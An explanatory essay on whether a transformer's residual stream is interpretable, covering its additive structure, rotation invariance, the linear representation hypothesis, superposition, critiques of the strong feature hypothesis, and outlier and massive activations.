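# Are the contents of a transformer's residual stream readable?

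## What the residual stream is and what its layout guarantees

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. While it processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment, and each of its layers takes that list as input and adds something to it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, call this list the residual stream. Many of them think it is readable, meaning that certain directions in it stand for things a person can name. Anyone can check in the code how the layers add to the list, but not whether a direction stands for anything, because that depends on what the network learned in training.

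### From a text to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A table called the embedding then gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. This list has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the paper that gave the residual stream its present role in interpretability. Each token's position has its own stream, which starts as that token's embedding vector.

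A stack of layers follows, and each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of what it extracts from their streams, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector of the stream's length, and adds that vector to the stream.

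Before either part takes its input, a normalisation step scales the vector to a standard size. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, its gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first and adds a learned constant at the end. In most current designs, this step acts on a copy and leaves the stream unchanged. After the last layer and one final normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

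### An exact sum

Write x₀ for the embedding vector and oₖ for the output of the k-th component, whether attention or MLP. The update rule is

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + oₖ,  where oₖ = Fₖ(norm(xₖ₋₁)),

with the qualification that attention also takes in the streams at earlier positions. No step multiplies or overwrites the stream. Applying the rule from the bottom of the network to the top therefore gives the final vector as

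x = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ.

In GPT-3, which has 96 layers with an attention part and an MLP each, the final residual stream is the sum of 193 vectors, counting the initial embedding as one. Most of these vectors can be split further. Textbooks describe an attention layer as stacking the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplying it by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products, so each head makes its own addition to the stream. An MLP's output is likewise a sum of one vector per neuron, which is the neuron's value times its column of the second matrix, plus a constant in models that have one.

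The sum would carry straight through to the scores if the normalisation did not stand in between. The score of a token is a dot product: multiply the final vector entry by entry with the token's row of the unembedding, and add up. Dot products distribute over sums. Of the steps in LayerNorm, subtracting the average is a fixed linear map, and the gains and constants are fixed as well, so one can fold all of these into the neighbouring weights. What remains is division by a single number s, the size of the vector, which depends on everything in it. Hold s at the value it had in a given run, and the score of a token with (folded) unembedding row u is exactly

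score = (u·x₀ + u·o₁ + … + u·oₙ) / s,

up to a constant that does not depend on the text. Every component then has a definite share of every score.

Holding s fixed gives each component's correct share of the score for the run that happened, but these shares can poorly predict what removing a component would do. Suppose the stream is the sum of two contributions, (3, 0) and (0, 4). The sum, (3, 4), has length 5. Suppose also that the normalisation divides by this length, and that a token's score is the first coordinate of the result. The score is 0.6, with all of it from (3, 0) and none from (0, 4). Deleting (0, 4) nevertheless changes the normalised vector to (1, 0) and raises the score to 1. In a real network the prediction gets worse still, because every later layer would also compute something different from the changed input. Elhage and colleagues mention a related problem: paths that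 pass through different sets of layers involve different values of s, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

The plain sum also requires normalisation to act on a copy of the running sum. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, for example, assumes this "pre-norm" arrangement. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) instead writes the forward pass with normalisation applied to the running sum itself after each addition. In a network that actually works this way, each step rescales everything before it, so the final vector is a weighted sum whose weights vary from text to text.

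### A shared channel

Based on this algebra, Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Researchers now say that a component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the vector by its input matrix and "writes" to it when it adds its output. Both operations are linear, apart from the normalisation.

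Because the residual stream is linear, we can calculate how one layer directly affects another far above it. If an early MLP writes through an output matrix W_O and an MLP twenty layers later reads through an input matrix W_I, the direct effect of the early neurons on the inputs of the late ones is the product W_I W_O, just as if the two blocks were adjacent. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and a later neuron reads it with weights (1, 2). Each unit written along (1, 0) shifts the neuron's input by 1, while writing along (2, −1) leaves the input unchanged because 2 − 2 = 0. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's many dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap.

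Virtual weights describe only the direct path between two components and omit how the layers in between process the same signal. Normalisation also scales the connection by a factor that changes with the text. Because virtual weights are computed from the model's weights alone, they can be large for two components that are never active on the same passage.

Whatever one layer passes to another has to fit into the stream's dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues expected these to be in very high demand. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the 25 blocks below therefore hold 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 above. They infer that the information passed between layers must share dimensions, in overlapping directions (superposition), and that the stream should be unusually hard to interpret.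 The argument seems right about the stream's capacity but is weaker about the demand on it, because the number of neurons is an upper limit on what the blocks could send, and nobody had measured how much they need to send. The only related measurement they report is that, in wide models, the embedding and unembedding vectors were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the room to the layers between. Later layers may also free up space by writing the negative of an earlier output, which cancels its effect even though it is formally still part of the sum.

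"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" concludes that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study", although people often cite it in support of reading the stream. Elhage and colleagues preferred to multiply out the weights and follow each contribution to the logits. The models they studied had at most two layers and no MLPs, an omission they called a major weakness. The algebra holds in a model of any size, but they learned what particular heads do by examining those heads, so those findings don't automatically carry over to other models.

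### What the sum leaves open

An untrained transformer with random weights has the same layout as a trained one. Its final vector is still the exact sum of the embedding and the component outputs, it has virtual weights between every pair of layers, and each head's share in each token's score can be computed to any precision. These figures are correct, but they describe noise. If an argument that a direction is meaningful would apply equally well to this network, it is only an argument about the architecture.

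The smallest transformer that Elhage and colleagues discuss has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its scores form a table, W_U W_E, with one entry for each pair of tokens. Because its output depends only on the current token, the best it can do is match how often each token follows each other token in its training text, and training pushes the table towards the logarithms of those frequencies. An entry then has a simple meaning, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The layout guarantees that the table exists, but only training makes its entries agree with anything outside the model, and checking that they do requires comparing them with text. Larger models keep the same term as the path from embedding to unembedding that bypasses all layers, but even its meaning is less clear there, because other components predict part of the same pair frequencies.

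A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 1) is both (3, 0) + (0, 1) and (2, 2) + (1, −1). The layout splits the stream according to which component added what. A claim that the stream contains a direction for French, say, relies on a different split, by concept. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the two splits match, since one head could add pieces of several concepts in a single output, and ten components could each add a tenth of one concept.

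### Why an axis has no meaning of its own

The layout of the residual stream gives no reason to expect that a single stored number, such as the seventeenth, stands for anything on its own. A two-dimensional example is enough to show why.

Suppose the stream vector is h = (3, 1) and a later component reads it with the weights w = (1, 2). The component receives 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. If both vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, the stream vector becomes (−1, 3), the weights become (−2, 1), and the component still receives 2 + 3 = 5. If an earlier component adds (1, 0) to the original stream, the later component receives 6 instead of 5. In the rotated network the earlier component adds (0, 1), and the later component again receives 6. The same holds for other angles. A rotation of about 53 degrees turns the original pair into (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the component receives −1 + 6 = 5. The first coordinate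 of the stream vector is 3, −1 or 1 in these three networks, although their outputs are identical.

The rotation still works with the MLP's nonlinear function, because that function acts on the 5 and never on the stream's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and the output matrix restores it afterwards. Ashkboos and colleagues prove the general statement for whole networks with RMSNorm, where Q is any orthogonal matrix, meaning any rotation or reflection of the stream's space. With vectors treated as rows, the network computes the same function after the embedding and all output matrices are multiplied by Q, and the input matrices and the unembedding by its transpose. The theorem holds for any weights, so it covers random networks as well as trained ones.

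They also used this to shrink models by rotating the signal between blocks onto the directions along which it varies most, then removing the directions along which it varies least. This cut up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples in the prompt.

Without normalisation, changes other than rotations and reflections would also preserve the dot product. For example, doubling the first entry of h and halving the first entry of w gives (6, 1) and (0.5, 2), whose dot product is still 5. But the new h is longer than the original, so a normalisation step would divide it by a different number. Rotations and reflections avoid this problem because they don't change a vector's length.

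Per-coordinate gains are a second complication, because each gain belongs to a particular axis. If the two axes of the example have gains of 2 and 1, and we leave out the common division, the reader receives 2·3·1 + 1·1·2 = 8. After the 53-degree turn, with the gains left where they were, it receives 2·1·(−1) + 1·3·2 = 4, and no other pair of gains would restore the original result for every stream vector. Folding the gains into the reader before the turn solves this. Its weights become (2, 2), the turn takes them to (−0.4, 2.8), and with the turned stream vector (1, 3) that gives 8 again. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out what is possible without folding. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, one can only reorder the axes and flip their signs. The 90-degree turn does just that, and it works as long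 as the gains are swapped along with the axes. Sweeney found no two coordinates with matching gains in five public checkpoints, so the restriction applies to models as people store them. The numbering is still arbitrary, since coordinate 17 in one copy of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy that behaves identically. In tests on seven architectures, permitted relabelings changed the logits by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error, while independent sign flips in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not allow, changed them by 105.8.

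LayerNorm needs one more change before the theorem applies. It subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation would move that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the embedding and the output matrices, so that the stream already has an average of zero when it reaches each normalization step. They also move the gains into the input matrices. These changes reduce LayerNorm to RMSNorm without changing the network's output.

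Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the claim on a working model with 200 million parameters. They trained it with a single gain shared by all coordinates, so no folding was necessary, and then multiplied random rotations into its matrices. The unrotated model's test loss was about 3.02 nats. Rotation worsened it on average by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, so rounding errors do not make the choice of axes matter either. Some axes do stand out after training, including in this model, but that has to be an effect of training, since the finished network works equally well when rotated.

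All of these rotations preserve dot products. They also preserve virtual weights, because the rotation in the writer's matrix cancels the one in the reader's. The coordinates of a direction in the stream depend on which rotated copy of the model happens to be stored, so any meaning the direction has comes from its relation to the components that write along it and the components that read it.

### Several streams in place of one

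Some recent models keep several residual streams at each position, and the guarantees still hold for them, at least in part, but need rewording. In this design, called hyper-connections, each component reads a weighted sum of the streams, usually four, and adds its output to each of them with a separate weight, while a small matrix mixes the streams with one another. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, expands this rule into a sum over all component outputs as before, except that each output passes through every later mixing matrix. Its manifold-constrained version (mHC) requires these matrices to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that sum to one. The average of the streams therefore still follows the old additive rule, with each output multiplied by a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) specifies that the weights and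 mixing matrices depend on the input, so an exact decomposition has to hold them fixed for the run, along with the normalisation scale. The rotation argument still holds, because mixing treats all coordinates of a vector alike, and the matrices that compute the weights can absorb the rotation as any reader can. Because the streams differ, describing a direction now requires saying which stream it is in. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an average cosine similarity of only 0.404 between the streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash after the first layer (identical directions would give 1). Most of the mixing in that model happens early. Switching it off in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0 to 21. The checkpoints of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash are public, and both use mHC. *Motif 3* (2026)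 describes a model with a modified four-stream version. Zhao and colleagues also list Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a gated residual over four branches, and Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams and no mixing. *GHC* (2026) calls the unmixed variant identity hyper-connections and reports performance comparable to mHC at lower overhead. In this variant, each stream is a plain sum of the embedding and the weighted outputs.

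## Stating the claim of readability so that it can be tested

Calling the residual stream readable can mean that someone has found a direction in it for a particular concept, such as French, or that a long enough list of directions would be enough to describe everything the vector holds. Researchers usually discuss both claims under one name, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear method and does not test it.

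The idea of readability can be split into five claims, ordered from weak to strong. In this list, a feature is any property that the model represents, whether of the input or of the computation.

1. *A linear readout can recover some concepts from the stream.* For a given concept, this fails if no weighted sum of the vector's entries predicts the concept well enough on new text.
2. *The model uses some of the directions found this way.* For a given direction, this fails if changing the stream along it leaves the output alone, or alters it in ways that the stated meaning does not predict.
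3. *Most features are single directions, and the vector is a sparse sum of them*, with only a few of the many possible terms present at once. This fails if many features need two or more dimensions, or if no sparse sum of meaningful directions comes close to the vector.
4. *The vector holds nothing else.* This fails if the remainder, after one subtracts the sum, still affects what later layers do.
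5. *Every direction has a meaning.* One direction without a meaning is enough to refute it.

### Decoding a concept and using it

A claim about "some" concepts is nearly impossible to lose. Whenever a concept fails the test, Lee and colleagues observe, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". They therefore want each claim to name one model, one place in it, one feature and one distribution of texts. In that setting, the model represents the feature y linearly if there are weights W and a constant b such that

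average over texts x of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the vector at the chosen place and ε is an error agreed on beforehand. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, ε = 0.05 demands an accuracy of 95%. The average has to cover new texts, because linear readouts are flexible. In 4,096 dimensions one can generally fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 texts perfectly, coin tosses included.

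The result of a readability test can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and others on a small model trained on Othello games. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from the stream vector, distinguished black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained probes to predict whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The low first score came from labeling the stones by color and did not show that the model lacked a linear code for the board.

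High accuracy can also mislead. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions. At the best layer, projection onto a single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, as many as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier given only weighted word counts reached 96%, so the direction may track the vocabulary of maths problems rather than reasoning, and the decoding score is consistent with either.

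A probe may decode a concept perfectly even though the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model adds (2, −1) to the stream for French text and (−2, 1) for English. A probe can separate the two languages without error, but the neuron from the earlier example, which reads with weights (1, 2), receives 0 in both cases. If all later components read the same way, the difference has no effect on the model's later computation. A direction is readable if the stream's projection onto it tracks, on new text, a concept that a person can state. A direction is used if changing the stream along it alters the later computation as its stated meaning predicts. Showing that a direction is used requires an intervention, which means changing the stream during a run and observing the effect.

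A successful intervention on one structure does not show that the model represents the concept only there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. The model may also represent refusal in other structures that nobody has looked for.

### More features than dimensions

If a model had no more features than dimensions, it could give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others, and a projection would recover each without interference. The things a language model has to tell apart presumably outnumber its few thousand dimensions. The proposed solution is superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions, on directions that are not quite orthogonal. The vector is then

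h = b + x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₘuₘ,

with a constant b, unit directions uᵢ and strengths xᵢ, where m exceeds the number of dimensions and most strengths are zero on any given text.

Two dimensions can hold three features, provided that the features rarely occur together. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. Suppose also that b is zero and every active feature has strength 1. If only the first feature is active, the projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that set negative values to zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first two features are active, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the neurons pick out the correct features but at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no reader can distinguish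 this text from one on which none of the features is active.

Features interfere far less in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 20 features of strength 1 are active, each shifts the projection on an unrelated direction by about 1/64, with random sign. These shifts mostly cancel, so the total noise is about √20/64 ≈ 0.07. The projection is close to 1 for an active feature and close to 0 for an inactive one, and a threshold at 0.5 is seven standard deviations above zero. Even with a million stored features, false alarms would practically never occur.

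The scheme fails when too many features are active at once. With 200 active, the noise grows to 0.22, about 1.2% of the inactive features cross the threshold, and a million stored features produce about 12,000 false alarms per vector. The calculation also assumes that features have random directions and equal strengths. A single feature of strength 10 adds 0.16 to a typical projection, and related features may lie much closer together than random ones unless training has pushed them apart.

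So the storage is possible, but that doesn't show that language models do it. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which this happened with no more features than neurons. Methods that learn a dictionary of directions, such as sparse autoencoders, can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

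Without the requirement that the directions mean something, any set of vectors would satisfy the third claim, because a dictionary with one entry per vector reproduces each vector with a single term. For the fourth claim, even a small remainder can matter. A vector of 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1 has a length of about 64. A sum that reproduces 99% of its squared length leaves a remainder of length 6.4, which is enough for about 40 perpendicular features of strength 1. Testing also can't prove that there is "nothing else"; it can only fail to find anything, because the claim covers things nobody has thought to look for.

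### Why some directions have no meaning

No experiment is needed to reject the fifth claim, because some directions mix two concepts. Suppose the projection onto one direction is 1 when a text is French and 0 otherwise, and the projection onto a perpendicular direction is 1 when the text is about football and 0 otherwise. The projection onto the direction halfway between them is the sum of the two divided by √2. It is 0.71 for both a French recipe and an English football report, and 1.41 for a French football report, so it doesn't track any single concept.

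To make a testable claim, someone has to supply a finite list of directions and assert that every direction on it has a meaning. If combinations such as "French plus football" also count as meanings, then every direction means some weighted combination of whatever the meaningful ones stand for, and no observation could count against the claim that directions have meanings. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions, for example, would "mean" a few hundredths of nearly everything.

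### Formal versions, and an inner product that training does not fix

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis its best-known mathematical form. They separated three ideas that had shared one name: that the differences between matching pairs of words share a direction, that a linear probe can measure a concept, and that adding a vector can change one concept without changing others. They then proved how the three are related at the end of the model, where the probability of a token is proportional to exp(λ·γ), with λ the final vector and γ the token's row of the unembedding.

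A concept, for them, is a contrast between words, such as male and female, shown by pairs like king and queen. The concept has an "unembedding representation" g if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all other such differences are positive multiples of g. Measurement follows in one line. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", then

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ·g,

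for some positive α that may vary from pair to pair. Given that the differences line up, g is automatically a linear probe for the concept. That they line up is the empirical part.

Changing the concept requires another vector, which Park and colleagues call the "embedding representation" l. It is the shift between contexts that differ in the target concept but not in any concept that can vary independently of it. Gender and language can vary independently, as king, queen, roi and reine show, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot. The vector l must satisfy l·g > 0 for the target concept and l·g′ = 0 for every independent one, so adding l changes the odds of "queen" over "king" but not the odds of "roi" over "king".

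A small example shows how l and g can differ. Suppose a model stores concept A by adding x·(1, 0) and concept B by adding y·(1, 1), so that the vector is (x + y, y). The weights (1, −1) recover x exactly, and (0, 1) recover y. Adding (1, 0) strengthens A alone, but adding A's readout vector (1, −1) raises x by 2 and lowers y by 1. A good probe can therefore be a poor steering vector, even though both have the same number of entries.

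An inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths, can convert probe vectors into steering vectors. Under the ordinary inner product, the probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) have a cosine of −0.71. Under ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), they are perpendicular. Multiplying by M also turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), which are the matching steering vectors. Park and colleagues prove that if an inner product makes all independent concepts perpendicular, and there are enough of these concepts, it converts each probe vector into the matching steering vector. They call such an inner product causal.

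Training does not select this rule or any other. The training objective depends on λ and γ only through the probabilities. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose can change the angles without changing any probability. Folding the gains of the final normalisation into the unembedding is a routine example. Suppose two difference vectors between tokens are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If the first axis has a gain of 2, folding changes them to (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6, but the model behaves identically. Cosines between vectors written to the stream are more stable, because the rotations discussed earlier preserve them, but a stable cosine does not guarantee that similar directions have similar meanings.

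Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude more broadly that whether a claim depends on an inner product is determined by the kind of evidence given for it. Showing that a difference is constant, or that a readout works, requires no angles, but reporting a cosine does. Aligned differences also remain aligned under any change by A. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

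Park and colleagues had to pick an inner product for their tests. The perpendicularity requirement leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions, and they write that they have no principle for choosing them. They set them all to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, estimating each concept's direction from all its word pairs except the one under test. For 26 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with that direction far better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. When they added increasing multiples of the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live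 the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

These checks on measurement and steering are stronger evidence than their finding that independent concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that directions are nearly perpendicular in almost every case, even when they shouldn't be. Under superposition, unrelated directions should have small cosines anyway, and Lee and colleagues add that the covariance step can make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

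The theorems are also narrow. The method handles only two-way contrasts between single tokens, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal. All of this mathematics concerns the last layer. The 2023 paper says that it does not address intermediate layers, so its proofs do not justify a probe at layer 15.

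### Does the layout favour directions?

A popular informal argument about the middle of the network is that, because components read the stream through matrices, any later component can access a concept that lies along a direction if its weights are set appropriately. Lee and colleagues trace one of the earliest versions to Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who suggested in 2023 that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation. The survey calls this largely speculative.

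The argument works best for the unembedding. The unembedding has no nonlinear step of its own, so anything in the stream that favours one word over another must by then lie along the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. The argument also has some force for a single MLP neuron. Suppose a concept is present when the stream is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Any weighted sum averages to zero over each pair, and adding a constant shifts both averages equally, so no linear readout can separate the cases where the concept is present from those where it is absent.

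Two neurons, however, can detect the concept. One computes h₁ + h₂, the other computes −h₁ − h₂, and both set negative results to zero. Their outputs add up to 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. An MLP has thousands of neurons, so it can easily decode a nonlinear code of this kind. It may then write the result back along a single direction, which saves work if many later components need the concept. If only one MLP needs it, writing it back saves no work, so this argument gives little reason to expect a direction.

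Attention also weakens the argument for single directions, because a head reads many dimensions at once and can read a feature spread over a plane as easily as one on a line. Ease of reading therefore favours linear subspaces, of which single directions are the simplest kind. Like any argument from the layout, this one cannot show that the model has learned the concept at all.

The measurements fit the argument only loosely. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. They also report work by Merullo and others, in which a linear map from a country's vector to its capital's worked well, but one from a company's vector to its chief executive's did not, although models know both kinds of fact. The relations that were linear were those whose two terms often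 occur together in the training data. If models used linear codes mainly because they take little computation, it's hard to see why some well-learned facts would lack them.

### The strong feature hypothesis and its critics

The best-known criticism of the ambitious claims is Lewis Smith's essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith, who had worked with sparse autoencoders, wrote it in a personal capacity while on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He accepted that networks represent some features as directions, but doubted that they represent all features that way. He also doubted that each of these directions stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation, an assumption he calls monosemanticity. If both assumptions were true, a big enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend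 this conclusion, but he found it implied in plans to check whether every one of a model's features is safe.

He objects to monosemanticity because nobody can say what a simple concept is. "Dog", for example, could be simple or a compound of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary that is too large may learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape, and miss the six directions the model uses. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore make it a less accurate description of how the model works. Some directions may also have a clear function but no counterpart in the text, like a loop counter in a program. A person who looks only at the passages where such a direction is active would struggle to name it, even though its meaning can be stated as "number of steps so far". This is a problem with that method of finding meanings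 more than it is evidence that the meanings don't exist.

Smith's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without containing an explicit statement of it. A chess program may always move knights correctly because of many small circuits, with no direction that represents the rule. But knowledge in the weights need never appear in the residual stream, so a list of directions could account for everything in the stream and still omit much of what the model knows. The example therefore refutes the list as a complete description of the model, but it doesn't affect the fourth claim, which is about the vector.

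Smith puts the most effort into answering the defence that many features have yet to be found. Anthropic's researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million directions and speculated that orders of magnitude more remained to be found. Smith suggests that one of the main reasons people hold this view is that models can state facts for which no one has found a feature. He replies that this is evidence of undiscovered features only if knowing a fact requires a direction for it, which is the point in dispute. He read a diagram that Olah and others published in July 2024 as a plain statement of the strong view. But according to Lee and colleagues, Olah stressed that same year that "feature" is not a simple notion.

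Another defence drops the requirement that a feature have only one dimension. Yao and colleagues hold that a feature can be linear and still span a plane, as in the circular codes that some models use for days of the week. This keeps linearity but gives up "single directions" in the third claim. In the discussion under his essay, Smith called retreating to a vaguer definition of "feature" a common move. He said that a mechanism that is hard to express through directions with specific functions would count as evidence against the strong view. When a commenter proposed the MLPs as an obvious case, Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. He explained that, on the strong view, whatever an MLP does beyond approximate operations on directions is noise. The commenter thought it wishful to hope that exactly the nonlinear parts would not matter.

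Smith later reviewed his own essay and decided that its title should have said "is wrong" rather than "could be wrong". He now thought one argument had always refuted the version with monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a real difficulty for anyone who uses features to explain understanding, but it doesn't affect the more modest claims that a projection tracks a concept on new text, or that changing the projection changes the output as predicted. Smith finds it more defensible to claim that directions are the model's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, though he remains sceptical of that too.

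By his account, the field has largely moved away from the strong view. Barez and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers agree less about the weak version. Smith called it well supported by experiments, and later defended the claim, saying it meant that one can often find networks that represent something along a direction. Lee and colleagues think so loose a statement barely counts as a hypothesis, since a result about gender in one model is not evidence about sentiment in another.

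## Checking whether the stream's coordinates have meanings

The easiest test of readability is to look at the stored numbers one axis at a time and check whether any of them varies with a concept. Some axes do stand out in trained models, though the rotation argument gives no reason to expect them to. If a model's features pointed in random directions, each feature would spread over all d coordinates and add roughly 1/√d of its strength to each, so no axis should stand out.

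### Axes with outsized values

Kovaleva and others described such outlier dimensions in 2021. Removing them significantly lowered performance on downstream tasks, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), and some researchers concluded that these dimensions encode knowledge about the task. The primer also cites work from 2022 in which the size of the outliers in a token's vector correlated strongly with how often the token occurred in training.

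Timkey and van Schijndel, also in 2021, found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominate the cosine similarity between vectors, and that these were not the dimensions that mattered most to the model's behaviour. A single large entry can do this. If two vectors each have 1,000 unrelated entries of typical size 1, plus a shared entry of 60, their dot product is about 3,600 and their squared lengths are about 4,600, so their cosine is about 0.78.

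*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a more extreme version, in which a very few entries are up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur on two fixed axes, 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely the same whatever the text is about. They cause later positions to attend to these tokens, which makes the attention heads add a nearly constant vector at those later positions. Sun and colleagues call them indispensable to the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in Gemma-3 they exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500, and turned into infinities.

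Until recently, it was unclear how a token acquires a massive activation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace it to one axis, fixed for a given model, in the input of one feed-forward block. Once the value on this axis is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the block's output approaches a quadratic expression that mixes a few columns of its output matrix, and those columns already have the massive entries. The model therefore uses this axis, but a person who reads it learns little about the text beyond whether the token is about to get a massive activation.

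### Tracing the outliers to the optimiser

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. Tim Dettmers had found coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other, and in a 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues asked why such outliers fall on the stored axes. Their own model had a stream of 1,280 dimensions, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 axes on which some value went beyond ±6.

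That cut-off is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. One treats the entries x of a single token's vector as a sample with mean μ and computes

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]².

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The entries of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of sums of such vectors, so a stream whose features ignore the axes should also have a kurtosis of 3. A single outlier can raise it greatly. With 1,279 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution and one entry of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. After a random rotation, the large component adds only about 0.56 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis drops back to about 3. Likewise, the real model's kurtosis was far above 3 on the stored axes and almost exactly 3 after a rotation.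 A kurtosis above 3 reveals a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features with normally distributed strengths could align exactly with the axes and still give 3.

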